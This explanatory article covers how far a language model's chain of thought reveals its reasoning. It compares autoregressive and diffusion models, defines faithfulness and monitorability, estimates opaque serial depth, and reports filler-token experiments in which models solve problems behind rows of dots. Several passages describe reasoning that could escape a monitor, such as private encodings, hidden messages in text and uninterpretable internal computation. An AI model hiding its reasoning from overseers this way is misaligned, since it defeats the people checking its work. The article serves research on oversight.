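# What a readable chain of thought reveals about a model's reasoning and what it hides

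## How language models produce readable intermediate text

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes while working on a problem, before its final answer. Writing it tends to improve the answer. Developers also read it to find mistakes, and safety researchers read it to find signs of cheating. The text can show what intermediate results a model reached without showing the procedure that produced and used them. How much of that procedure stays hidden depends partly on how the model generates text. Most of today's leading models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token (roughly, one word or part of a word) after another. Text-diffusion models instead start with a block of random tokens and revise the whole block until it stops changing.

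### From text to probabilities

A program called a tokenizer cuts the input into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists a vocabulary of about 262,000 entries for Gemma 4, a family of models that anyone can download. Gemma 4's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so 44 takes two tokens.

The embedding matrix has one row for each vocabulary entry, a vector of numbers that the model learned in training. The model looks up the vector for each input token and sends these vectors through a stack of layers. Gemma 4 and most other language models are transformers, in which each layer uses attention to mix information from other positions in the text into each position's vector, then transforms the result with a feedforward network. The vectors that the layers produce are called activations, and unlike tokens,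 they are not readable by people.

One run through all the layers is a forward pass. At the end of it the model turns the last vector at a position into a score, or logit, for every entry in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(ℓ(v)/τ) / Σ exp(ℓ(u)/τ)

Here ℓ(v) is the logit of token v, the sum runs over all tokens u, and τ is the temperature. Lowering the temperature concentrates probability on the tokens with the highest logits, and raising it spreads probability more evenly. Suppose there were only three possible tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At 0.4, the first token's probability rises to about 0.92. Sampling means drawing a token at random according to these probabilities.

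The entropy of a prediction, −Σ p(v) ln p(v), measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is zero when one token has all the probability and about 12.5 when all 262,000 tokens are equally likely.

### Writing one token at a time

Take the question "What is 12 + 7 + 25 + 9?" and a model that writes three steps before answering:

12 + 7 = 19
19 + 25 = 44
44 + 9 = 53

The first forward pass takes in the question and produces probabilities for the next token. The sampler draws "1", the program appends it to the question, and the next pass takes in the longer text and yields "2". This repeats, one pass per token, until the model produces a token that marks the end. By the second line, the 19 is part of the input, so later passes can use it without adding 12 and 7 again. Single passes also do computation that the text doesn't show. For example, the first digit of 44 already has to include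 the carry from 9 + 5, which is never written out.

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as one function M that the program applies over and over:

S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k))

A language model starts with the user's input and adds one token at a time to the sequence. Each new token depends on the sequence so far and, because sampling is random, on the random seed. The model has a fixed number of layers however hard the problem is, which limits the work it can do in one pass. Writing tokens lets it do more work than one pass allows, because the result of each pass becomes part of the input to the next.

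The token sequence carries over from one pass to the next. In practice, the software also stores some activations from earlier positions in the key-value cache to avoid computing them again. Levy and colleagues point out that the model could recompute everything in this cache from the tokens. This works because attention in an autoregressive model is causal, meaning that each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, so a new token never changes the activations before it. However, a person reading the tokens can't necessarily see everything that later passes use. The stored activations at "19" may well encode results that the model never wrote down, and later passes draw on those activations.

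A token stays in the text once the model has written it. In an example from Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), Gemma 4 was asked to calculate 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² and state the answer before the reasoning. It wrote −1, then correctly worked out that the answer was −25, and could only add a correction at the end.

The usual remedy is to have the model write its working before its answer. Gemma 4 has a thinking mode in which it writes a reasoning trace and then responds. In Google DeepMind's tests, the 26-billion-parameter version scored 88.3% with thinking and 80.0% without on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. Over seven benchmarks, the model wrote about 7,200 tokens per problem with thinking and 1,800 without.

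### Revising a whole block

Diffusion models first became common as image generators. In training, a program corrupts data with varying amounts of noise, and a network learns to predict the clean original. To generate something new, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. For images, noise means small random changes to the pixels, but researchers took a long time to find a good equivalent for words. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026), in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, date the turning point to 2024, when diffusion models that work directly on tokens began to match autoregressive models at small scale.

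The block that such a model revises is called its canvas, and one revision of the whole canvas is called a denoising step. In the invented example below, the canvas has six tokens. The prompt asks whether 91 is a prime number and asks for the answer before the reason. Tokens in italics are random.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | *plum* | *door* | *9* | *the* | *grey* | *run* |
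| After step 1 | Yes | , | *kite* | × | *4* | *moon* |
| After step 2 | *drum* | , | 7 | × | 1 | 3 |
| After step 3 | No | , | 7 | × | 1 | 3 |
| Step 4 | No | , | 7 | × | 1 | 3 |

At each step, one forward pass gives token probabilities for all six positions. The sampler draws a token for each position, keeps the draws where the model is confident, and replaces the rest with new random tokens. Step 1 settles little more than a comma, a multiplication sign and a tentative "Yes". In step 2, the factors 7 and 13 become likely, which leaves the first position evenly split between "Yes" and "No", so the sampler re-randomises it. In step 3, the factors are in the text and the model predicts "No" for the first position. Step 4 gives the same predictions with high confidence, so the process stops.

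Keeping all the draws at once can produce words that don't fit together, because the sampler draws each position separately and no draw can depend on the others in the same step. Kuleshov and colleagues give the example of "she sell", where each word would be fine next to a different neighbour. Such clashes are rare where the model is nearly certain.

The "Yes" in the table could disappear because the example uses uniform diffusion, which adds noise by replacing tokens with random ones from the vocabulary. Nothing marks a token as noise, so the network has to predict every position again at each step, and any token can still change. In masked diffusion, which is more common, the noise is a special mask token. The sequence starts as all masks, and each step fills in some of them. A filled position usually stays the same. Kuleshov and colleagues attribute this to training, which corrupts text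 only by adding masks, so the network has no examples of wrong words to correct.

Developers have found ways to let a model change positions it has already filled. Some samplers mask a few of these positions again so that the model can refill them, and *Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026) describes a model with a second mode that rewrites filled positions.

A model that can revise its text may still change little of it. *Sumi* (2026) reports a test in which an open uniform-diffusion model, also called Sumi, ran extra denoising steps after its text was complete. Between 58% and 100% of these steps overwrote a token, but at most 1% of the final tokens differed from the first version, mostly because changed tokens later changed back. The test covers only one model and only steps taken after the text was complete, so it provides little evidence about how much tokens change earlier.

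### DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma is an experimental text-diffusion model that Google DeepMind released for anyone to download in 2026. Its developers started with the trained weights of an autoregressive model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, and trained them further to denoise blocks of text. The extra training used less than a tenth as many tokens as the original training. Gemma 4 26B A4B has about 25 billion parameters, of which about 3.8 billion are active for any one token.

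Attention runs in both directions within the 256-token canvas, so a word near the start can depend on a word near the end. The canvas tokens also attend to the prompt, which the same network has already processed with ordinary causal attention and stored in a cache.

Generation takes at most 48 denoising steps per canvas. The temperature falls linearly from 0.8 towards 0.4 over those steps, so later draws favour likely tokens more strongly. At each step, the sampler ranks the positions from lowest entropy to highest and accepts draws in that order as long as the entropies of those already accepted total no more than 0.1. Suppose the six positions in step 1 of the example had entropies of 0.65, 0.02, 0.90, 0.06, 0.80 and 1.10. The sampler first accepts the comma (0.02) and the multiplication sign (0.06). Their total is 0.08, which is within the limit, so the sampler also accepts the next position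 in the ranking, the doubtful "Yes" at 0.65. The sampler accepts at least one position at every step, however uncertain the model is.

Keeping a token is therefore a weaker commitment than it sounds. At the next step the sampler draws again at all 256 positions and works out the accepted set from nothing. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, recorded these choices over 600 generations and counted 4,524 occasions on which a position dropped out after the sampler had accepted it. The median was only two per generation, and in 220 generations it never happened. A position that drops out may of course get the same token back later. (They describe DiffusionGemma as a masked model, but Google DeepMind's own report is clear that it uses uniform diffusion.)

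The process stops early if the average entropy across the canvas is at most 0.005 and the most likely token at every position is the same as in the previous step. The model returns a canvas of those most likely tokens, so leftover random ones never reach the user. In Google DeepMind's evaluations with thinking mode on, the process took about 12 steps on average, with about 9 for grade-school arithmetic problems and 17 for competitive programming.

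On the arithmetic problem that Gemma 4 got wrong, DiffusionGemma's leading candidate was also −1 at first. It changed to −15 one step later, and after five steps in total the canvas had settled on −25, with the correct working below it. A reader who sees only the finished text can't tell that the answer changed, which makes the text harder to treat as a record of the reasoning.

DiffusionGemma's appeal is its speed. It produces around 20 tokens per forward pass and roughly 1,500 per second on a single high-end chip. But it is less accurate than the model it came from, scoring 69.1% on the 2026 AIME against 88.3%, though the two score almost the same on the grade-school problems.

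Canvas tokens are not the only thing that passes from one denoising step to the next. On their own they would waste most of what a forward pass computes, since the sampler overwrites every uncertain position with a random token and any half-formed prediction there would vanish. DiffusionGemma therefore also passes on a self-conditioning vector for each position. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, give the formula:

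S = softmax(ℓ/τ) · W_E

ℓ/τ stands for the logits after scaling by the temperature, and W_E is the embedding matrix. The softmax gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and multiplying by W_E takes the average of all their embedding vectors, weighted by those probabilities. If a position is 70% "eight" and 30% "nine", its vector is 0.7 times the embedding of "eight" plus 0.3 times the embedding of "nine". So S carries the model's current guesses at each position, runners-up included, blended into one vector. At the next step a small network transforms S, and the model adds the result to the embeddings of the tokens on the canvas. Before the first step there are no guesses to pass on, and S is zero.

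This differs from the autoregressive loop, where the tokens are enough to reconstruct everything that carries over. The canvas tokens of one denoising step are not enough to reconstruct S, because many different sets of probabilities could have produced the same tokens. Experiments are needed to show whether people can still read the vectors.

Answers longer than 256 tokens take several canvases. When the model finishes one, it adds the tokens to the prompt, processes them causally into the cache, and starts a new random canvas with S reset to zero. It can revise freely within the current canvas but cannot change earlier ones. Generation is therefore autoregressive from one canvas to the next, and only the text and what the model can recompute from it carry over. With thinking mode on, DiffusionGemma wrote an average of about 4,000 tokens per problem, or roughly 16 canvases, across seven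 of Google DeepMind's benchmarks.

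## The difference between knowing what was computed and knowing how

When a model adds 12, 7, 25 and 9 by writing 19, then 44, then 53, anyone can understand those three numbers. It is harder to know how the model got from 19 to 44. It might have added the units and carried the one, counted up in fives, or recalled the sum from its training data.

Engels and colleagues named these two kinds of knowledge in their audit of DiffusionGemma. A model has variable transparency if people can understand snapshots of its computational state, and algorithmic transparency if they can use those snapshots to reconstruct how it reached its output. A programmer who can print every variable at every step but can't see the code that changes them has variable transparency, but may not have algorithmic transparency.

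A state that isn't text, such as a vector, is transparent in the first sense if a tool can reliably turn it into something people understand. Algorithmic transparency comes in degrees, because people can describe the same process in more or less detail. Someone checking for cheating may only need to know that the model added 25 to 19, but an engineer who wants to explain why the model sometimes drops a carry needs a more detailed description.

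### Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

Three other terms overlap with these two. Legibility is whether a person can read and follow the text. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues had a language model grade chains of thought from 0 (gibberish, or the wrong language) to 4 (easy to follow throughout). A chain of thought can earn a 4 even if the reasoning is confused or has no bearing on the answer. Five reasoning models averaged between 97% and 99.9% of the maximum score on hard problems they had solved. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still define legibility differently.

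Two equally legible steps can have very different effects on a model's final answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) compares two steps from one model's attempt at a geometry problem. In both, the model writes that it may have made an error and should check. The researchers restarted the model many times from before and after each step and counted how often it reached the same final answer. The first step made no difference, while the second, which uncovered a sign error in the position of one point, raised the share from about 52% to 94%. The researchers also asked language models to identify the steps that mattered from the text alone. The best model without special training scored about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the measurements.

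Emmons and colleagues score a second property, coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. Even a text with full coverage may not show how the model reached its answer, because the model may have used different reasoning.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights parts of the input as the supposed reasons for each answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users would get better at spotting wrong answers, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided.

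Faithfulness applies only where there is an explanation to assess. A program that prints only numbers gives no explanation, so it is neither faithful nor unfaithful. It would still be algorithmically transparent if an engineer could work out its procedure from those numbers.

Monitorability is how well an observer who reads a model's text can infer specified properties of its behaviour, such as whether it cheated. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested a model on multiple-choice questions with and without a false claim that an expert favoured a wrong option. A second model, acting as monitor, had to tell which answers the claim had changed, and it was right in all 22 cases. The researchers then tried seven ways of finding the part of the network responsible, by copying activations from the run without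 the claim into the run with it. None of them isolated a compact mechanism. Nor had the monitor needed the reasoning at all, because a rule that looks only at the final answer also gets 22 out of 22. (As Li and colleagues say, failing to find a mechanism doesn't show that the reasoning was unfaithful.)

Monitoring can also fail for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. In their other experiment, a jury of three language models graded a model's analyses of possible security flaws in computer code. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, but gave the exact grade only 42% of the time. Grading every analysis "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. In one case, all three jurors accepted a coherent explanation in which null characters caused a buffer overflow, but two human reviewers rejected it as technically wrong.

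There was some evidence that the written reasoning was connected to the computation. Removing a direction in the model's activations associated with the step of identifying a vulnerability changed 15 of 59 verdicts, while removing random directions changed between 5 and 11. The gap is modest and the sample is small, so the result supports a causal link but doesn't establish that the text was faithful.

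### State over Tokens

Levy and colleagues use an analogy to explain why text can be essential to a computation without describing it. A person is in a room with a problem written on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was when they entered the room. In each interval, they can read the board and add one word.

Someone in this position would write down intermediate results to use after the next reset. They would probably leave out the mental arithmetic behind each result, and they might use abbreviations that nobody else understands. A visitor who reads the board may misunderstand it, even though it works well for the person in the room. The person stands for the model, the words on the board for tokens, and the ten seconds for the limited work that one forward pass can do.

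Levy and colleagues call this view State over Tokens. In computing, state is the information a process needs to continue. Unlike a log, which should record the steps already taken, a state can leave out anything the next computation doesn't need. They think the name "chain of thought" is misleading because it suggests that the text contains the whole reasoning process.

Their main example uses the Catalan numbers, which count things such as the ways to arrange matching pairs of brackets. There is one way with one pair, two with two pairs and five with three. The sequence starts from C(0) = 1, and each later number comes from all the earlier ones:

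C(n+1) = C(0)C(n) + C(1)C(n−1) + … + C(n)C(0)

A program that repeatedly applies this convolution rule, appending each result to its input, writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. It calculates the 42 as 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1, but the list doesn't show that calculation. Although the program needs the first five numbers to compute the 42, few people would call them an explanation of how it did so.

Levy and colleagues draw two warnings from this. The first is that the text may be incomplete. Besides leaving out the products, a program could compute two Catalan numbers at a time and write only the second of each pair, omitting half of the results too.

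Second, the text may mean something different to the model than to a reader. Suppose a program adds 10 to each number before writing it and subtracts 10 after reading it. The list 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 becomes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and the program works as well as before. Every number is legible, but a reader who takes the numbers at face value misunderstands the program's state, so the list lacks variable transparency until someone discovers the encoding.

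The example shows that a private code is possible, not that language models use one. Levy and colleagues themselves suggest that models can be expected to use words with their ordinary meanings, because they learn from enormous amounts of ordinary language and a private code might go against that training or take extra computation. Engels and colleagues similarly treat DiffusionGemma's finished text as understandable because it resembles the text of autoregressive models and is unlikely to be in code.

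### Several procedures can write the same list

Even a list that is complete and means what it appears to mean can leave the procedure open. The rest of the Catalan example is original arithmetic, not taken from Levy and colleagues. A second rule also generates the Catalan numbers:

C(n+1) = C(n) × 2(2n+1)/(n+2)

This ratio rule uses only the latest number and its position. For the last step, n is 4, so the rule gives 14 × 18/6 = 42. The two rules always give the same numbers, so nobody can tell from the output which one a program used. A third program might get each number from its position alone, using a formula or a stored table.

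To separate them, someone can stop the program just before it writes the last number, change one entry in the list, and let it continue.

| Procedure | Unedited: 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 | 2 changed to 3 | 14 changed to 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution rule | 42 | 47 | 44 |
| Ratio rule | 42 | 42 | 45 |
| Position only | 42 | 42 | 42 |

Changing the 2 to a 3 raises the middle product of the convolution from 4 to 9, so the total rises to 47. The ratio rule doesn't use that entry and still gives 42, as would a program that ignores the list, so this edit can't distinguish those two. Changing the 14 instead gives a different output for each of the three.

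The timing of the edit matters too. Suppose someone changes the 2 to a 3 as soon as it appears, and the program computes everything after it from the altered list. The convolution rule then gives 7, 20 and 63, while the ratio rule gives 7.5, 21 and 63. The final answers match by coincidence, so an experimenter who recorded only those would conclude that the edit had revealed nothing.

Editing the list can't reveal some differences in how programs compute the answer. Because the convolution sum is symmetric, a program could save work by calculating 2 × (1×14 + 1×5) + 2×2, which gives the same result as the full sum whatever numbers the list contains. Telling the two procedures apart would require looking inside the program, as researchers have done with a real model doing addition.

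The general argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The text records intermediate states.
2. More than one procedure can produce and use the same states.
3. Therefore, the text alone doesn't determine the procedure.

The Catalan rules illustrate the second premise, which seems to apply to any finite list of results. The first premise is more open to dispute, because a chain of thought contains sentences such as "now multiply the pairs and add" as well as results. A reader who finds the rule written down seems to have the procedure too.

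But later forward passes receive that sentence as more input, and their computation may or may not follow it. A program running the ratio rule could print "now multiply the pairs and add" above every number, and the numbers would still fit that description. Levy and colleagues make the same point about a model that writes "I need to reconsider this approach". The phrase may accompany a real change of approach or serve some other function in the computation. A written rule is evidence about the procedure, often good evidence, but someone still has to check it.

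### How far the text narrows the possibilities

Each extra step that a model writes out and uses leaves less of its computation unexplained. If a program wrote 14, 5, 4, 5 and 14 before adding them up to 42, the ratio rule would be an unlikely explanation, because it doesn't use those products. But a model still computes each product in a forward pass whose workings are hidden.

It is hard to know whether a model uses what it writes. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports experiments in which researchers randomly replaced values in a model's written working. The later steps and the final result changed to match, much as a program's output changes with the value of a variable. On easy subproblems, however, the models had learned shortcuts that bypassed the written reasoning, and replacing values did not have this effect. Smaller steps leave less hidden work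 between tokens, but they are also easier, so the model may not need the text to complete them.

The order in which a model writes tokens also limits how it could have computed them. In an autoregressive model, the token 42 can't influence the 14 before it. The amount of hidden work that fits between one token and the next is limited too, and researchers measure this limit as opaque serial depth. Together these limits rule out many procedures, but they don't show whether the model used the convolution rule or the ratio rule, because both use only earlier numbers and need little work at each step. A model may also compute a result internally well before writing it, so the order of the text isn't necessarily the order of the computation. Within a text-diffusion canvas, later tokens can influence earlier ones, so the constraint from token order doesn't apply.

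A deeper objection is that the tokens are part of the reasoning, so that reading them is more like watching a machine at work than hearing a report about it. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024), in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, puts this well. Long calculations depend on results passed on through the tokens, and if the model writes a row of dots instead, the benefit normally vanishes. (Researchers can train a model to gain something from dots, but even then it can't do longer sequences of dependent steps.)

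Levy and colleagues agree that the tokens are an important part of the process but deny that they reveal all of it. The convolution program uses the 2 to compute the 42, while the ratio program has the same 2 in the same place but doesn't use it in the last step. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, call the property missing from the second case necessity, meaning that the model's answer depends on its chain of thought. They point out that transcripts alone can't establish necessity, because doing so requires changing the text and observing the effect on the answer.

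These replies narrow the argument's conclusion but don't overturn it. A chain of thought can rule out many procedures, especially when the problem is hard and the steps are small, but identifying which of the remaining procedures the model used takes another kind of evidence.

### Whether anyone can know that the text is unfaithful

The same reasoning is a problem for people who say that chains of thought are unfaithful. Showing that an explanation misrepresents how a model reached its answer seems to require knowing how the model reached it, and nostalgebraist objects that nobody knows this for language models.

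According to nostalgebraist, the standard experiments test something easier than faithfulness, namely whether the final answer depends only on the chain of thought. That property is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness in the ordinary sense. Suppose a model solves an easy problem in one forward pass, then writes out its reasoning accurately and gives the answer. The text is a true account even though the answer doesn't depend on it. In another case, the text might openly give one reason for an answer while carrying a hidden message that gives a different one, so a reader gets the wrong reason even though the answer depends entirely on the text.

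Experiments that alter the text can also make an honest answer look unfaithful. In nostalgebraist's thought experiment, a machine takes control of a person's voice and makes them say that everyone in France speaks Italian. The machine then switches off, and the person has to finish the sentence "The language most commonly spoken in Paris is". Someone who says "French" is being honest, but the experimenter would call the answer unfaithful because it doesn't follow from what the machine made them say.

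This applies to the Catalan edits as well. A program that normally uses the convolution might also check its input, detect that 3 isn't a Catalan number, and change it back to 2. It would then answer 42, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that it never uses that entry. Simple programs don't correct their input this way, but a language model that has learned the sequence might, so the result of an intervention still needs interpretation, even though it is better evidence than reading.

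Better tools haven't removed the objection. Emmons and colleagues say they measure legibility and coverage instead of faithfulness for essentially the same reason, that nobody can fully interpret a model's internal computation as a reasoning process. Some researchers now build test cases in which they treat the true process as known. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that the resulting standards depend on the tasks and on how the test cases are built, and that a match with selected internal signals isn't a complete causal account.

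An experimenter can catch a particular omission in a chain of thought while knowing almost nothing else about the computation, so nostalgebraist's objection proves less than it may seem to. If adding an expert's opinion to a question reliably changes the answer, and the chain of thought never mentions the opinion, then the text has left out a cause. nostalgebraist accepts that chains of thought leave things out, and replies that people's explanations of their own decisions do too. This is a fair defence of reading chains of thought, but it doesn't justify treating them as complete.

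In places, Levy and colleagues claim more than this kind of evidence supports. In their abstract, they state without qualification that reasoning tokens "are not a faithful explanation of the model's actual reasoning process", and they later list this among three statements that hold. Elsewhere they write only that the text "fails to reliably be" faithful, and they end by asking whether it ever could be. The weaker claim withstands nostalgebraist's objection, because a few clear omissions are enough to show that a method is unreliable. The unqualified claim does not, because it covers every chain of thought, including the many whose underlying process nobody has examined.

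A flat denial that the chain of thought explains the model's reasoning might tell us little even if it were true. Jacovi and Goldberg argued in 2020 that any explanation simplifies the process it explains, so one can always find a case where the two differ. They called strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and asked researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and inputs. Yoav Goldberg is an author of both papers, and the earlier one seems the better guide here. If several procedures fit the same text, the text alone can't show whether the model followed the apparent one. For example, someone who reads 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and guesses that the program used the convolution rule may well be right.

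## How much of the computation has to pass through the text

A guess about a model's procedure is safer if the model had little room to do anything else out of sight. There is an argument that, on hard enough problems, the room runs out:

1. One forward pass can do only a limited number of steps in sequence.
2. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model has to pass intermediate results through tokens.
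3. Those tokens mean roughly the same to the model as they do to a reader.
4. Therefore, on such problems, a reader can see some of the intermediate results.

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah take the idea from a 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues and try to measure where the limit lies. Their conclusion concerns only variable transparency, so a model that has to write 14 before reaching 42 could still be using either of the Catalan rules.

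The number of steps that must happen in sequence matters here, rather than the total amount of work. Eight people can add up a long list of numbers faster than one because each can take part of the list, but they have no such advantage when every step needs the result of the step before. A forward pass can do a lot of work in parallel but only a few steps in sequence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under widely believed conjectures, an ordinary program can efficiently solve some problems that a shallow computation can't, even a very wide one. Planning a series of actions whose outcomes are partly random is an example.

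### Why results can't return to the first layer

A position's vector at each layer depends on vectors from the layer below, at the same position and earlier ones. Results can therefore move to higher layers and later positions, but never to lower layers. The key-value cache doesn't change this, because a later position that reads stored activations at layer 30 has only the remaining layers to use them. A result can go through the first layer again only if the model writes it as a token.

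Errors on two-step factual questions show the limit. To name the mother of the singer of "Superstition", a model first has to identify Stevie Wonder. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes evidence that early layers find the linking fact and later layers use it. In one of the studies it covers, Biran and colleagues found that many failures happened because the linking fact emerged too late. They then copied activations from a late layer back into an earlier one, a route the architecture lacks, and let the model continue from there. According to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), this corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers.

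### Opaque serial depth

Counting layers only roughly measures how much sequential work fits into a forward pass, because some kinds of layer involve more steps than others. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead break the network down into a circuit of simple operations. Each operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. The circuit's depth is the number of operations on the longest path from input to output, so operations that can happen at the same time count as one step.

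Different circuits can compute the same function f, so the definition uses the shallowest:

Depth(f) = min over circuits C ( max over paths P in C ( Length(P) ) )

The minimum covers only circuits whose size is polynomial in the number of parameters. Without that restriction, a gigantic table listing the output for every possible input would count as a shallow circuit.

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through a state that people can interpret. Someone has to decide which states count as interpretable. If every token counts, an autoregressive model's opaque serial depth is the depth of one forward pass.

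The paper's worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds the products, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Part of the network | Multiply | Add up | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
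| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | | | | 9 |

Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the network can add them in pairs and then add the two sums. Doubling the width of both hidden layers would raise the total number of steps only to 11, while adding a third hidden layer of four units would raise it to 13.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same calculation for Gemma 3, the family of models before Gemma 4. At the longest texts the models accept, the opaque serial depth is at most 4,490 for the version with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. The formula for the larger model is

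depth ≤ 11,322 + 20 log₂ T

where T is the length of the text in tokens. Ten of the model's 62 layers attend to the whole text, and each of them has to add up T numbers twice. Doubling the length of the text therefore adds only 20 steps. Going from 1,000 tokens to 128,000 raises the depth by about 1%, although it gives the model over a hundred times as many positions to work on in parallel. Writing is far more powerful. If the model writes 1,000 tokens, each can start a new pass from the results of the last, and the limit on the whole sequence rises to over 11 million.

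The figures are upper limits, because nobody can search every possible circuit for the shallowest one. An automated version of the calculation, which misses some simplifications, gives 14,856 for the same 27-billion-parameter model. Even a single addition inside a matrix multiplication counts as one step toward the 11,662, so the figure is not a number of reasoning steps. Only experiments can show how much reasoning fits into a pass, because that depends on what the model has learned.

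The measure is more useful for comparing designs. A recurrent network passes a vector from each position to the next within the same layer, so its opaque serial depth grows in proportion to the length of the text. Some experimental models feed their last internal vector back in as the next input, in place of a token. If people can't interpret those vectors, each one adds the depth of another forward pass. A model that could read and rewrite a permanent memory of uninterpretable vectors would have no fixed limit on its opaque serial depth. The depth of a text diffusion model depends on whether its self-conditioning vectors count as interpretable.

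### How much one token can carry

Gemma 3's vocabulary has 262,144 (2¹⁸) entries, so a token carries at most 18 bits, the equivalent of 18 yes-or-no answers. The 27-billion-parameter model predicts each token from a vector of 5,376 numbers. At 16 bits per number, that vector can hold about 86,000 bits, nearly 4,800 times as much as the token.

A typical token carries much less than 18 bits, because the model rarely finds all tokens equally likely. In the earlier example with three possible tokens, at probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the entropy is about 1.2 bits. (Entropy in bits uses logarithms to base 2 instead of natural logarithms.)

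This limits what the model can pass on, but doesn't measure how much computation went into it. The answer to "Is 91 a prime number?" carries at most one bit, and so does the answer for a 300-digit number, which takes far more computation. A token that the sampler draws at random from the whole vocabulary carries 18 bits and takes almost no computation. One token can't carry the model's whole internal state back to the first layer, so the model passes on only part of it, and a reader sees only that part.

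The limit of 18 bits per token also doesn't cover everything that later passes use, since they read the key-value cache as well. A thousand tokens could in principle carry 18,000 bits, which is plenty for a hidden message, so the limit alone doesn't prevent a private code.

### Rows of dots

Suppose the model has to produce a fixed row of dots before it answers. Each dot is a filler token, meaning that it is the same whatever the problem. It therefore carries 0 bits and can't pass information from the last layer back to the first, but it does give the model another position at which to compute. If the dots help, the gain comes from parallel work, apart from the few steps that a longer text adds to the limit.

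Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) noted in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that, in early tests, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when answering directly, but they warned against assuming the same of larger models. They also trained small transformers to use filler, which worked only when the training examples broke the task into parts that a model could handle in parallel.

More recent models benefit without such training. Brauer and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 and 2026 by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research. In one, 300 counting tokens (1, 2, 3 and so on) raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that chain three facts together from 18% to 34%.

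Brauer and colleagues ran similar tests on two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task gave the models a system of equations with meaningless variable names, such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and then asked about the last variable. Filler between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%, but filler before the question didn't help. When the researchers gave examples to a later model, Kimi K2.5, it could write the filler itself. It also became more accurate, though someone monitoring its output would have seen only a row of dots before a correct answer.

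This is consistent with the argument, even though solving the equations takes several dependent steps and none of them appears in the text. DeepSeek V3 solved 31% of the problems without filler, so the steps were few enough to fit into one pass. Brauer and colleagues looked for the intermediate values using the logit lens, a method that turns an internal vector into the tokens it makes most likely. Without filler, the values emerged in order through successive layers at the position of the answer. With 25 dots, they emerged in the same order of layers but were spread out over the dots. When the model wrote its working in words and numbers, each value emerged just before the model wrote it.

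So the dots seem to have helped DeepSeek V3 make fuller use of the depth it already had. The comparison rests on averaged pictures from a single task, and Brauer and colleagues don't claim that it proves a difference in algorithm. It still matters to anyone relying on the text, because opaque serial depth is only an upper limit on hidden sequential work, and a model that usually stays well below that limit may do more of this work when it has more positions available.

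There is good evidence that the dots hold intermediate results. Brauer and colleagues took pairs of problems with the same arithmetic but a different intermediate value, and copied the stored activations at the dots from one problem into the other. The model's answer changed in 35% of 409 pairs, but it switched to the other problem's answer in only 6%.

Not every gain from filler has this explanation. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) blocked filler tokens from attending to anything before them, so the model couldn't use them to work on the question. When the prompt contained no worked examples, Qwen3-235B still did better at multiplication with filler than without. They suggest that the extra tokens may have changed how the model spread its attention. In a self-hosted copy of Qwen3.5-397B, by contrast, filler made of words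 such as animal names cut multiplication accuracy from about 91% to almost zero, and the model abandoned the short answer format. A change in accuracy is therefore a poor measure of hidden reasoning unless researchers also examine the model's internals.

### What models solve without any working

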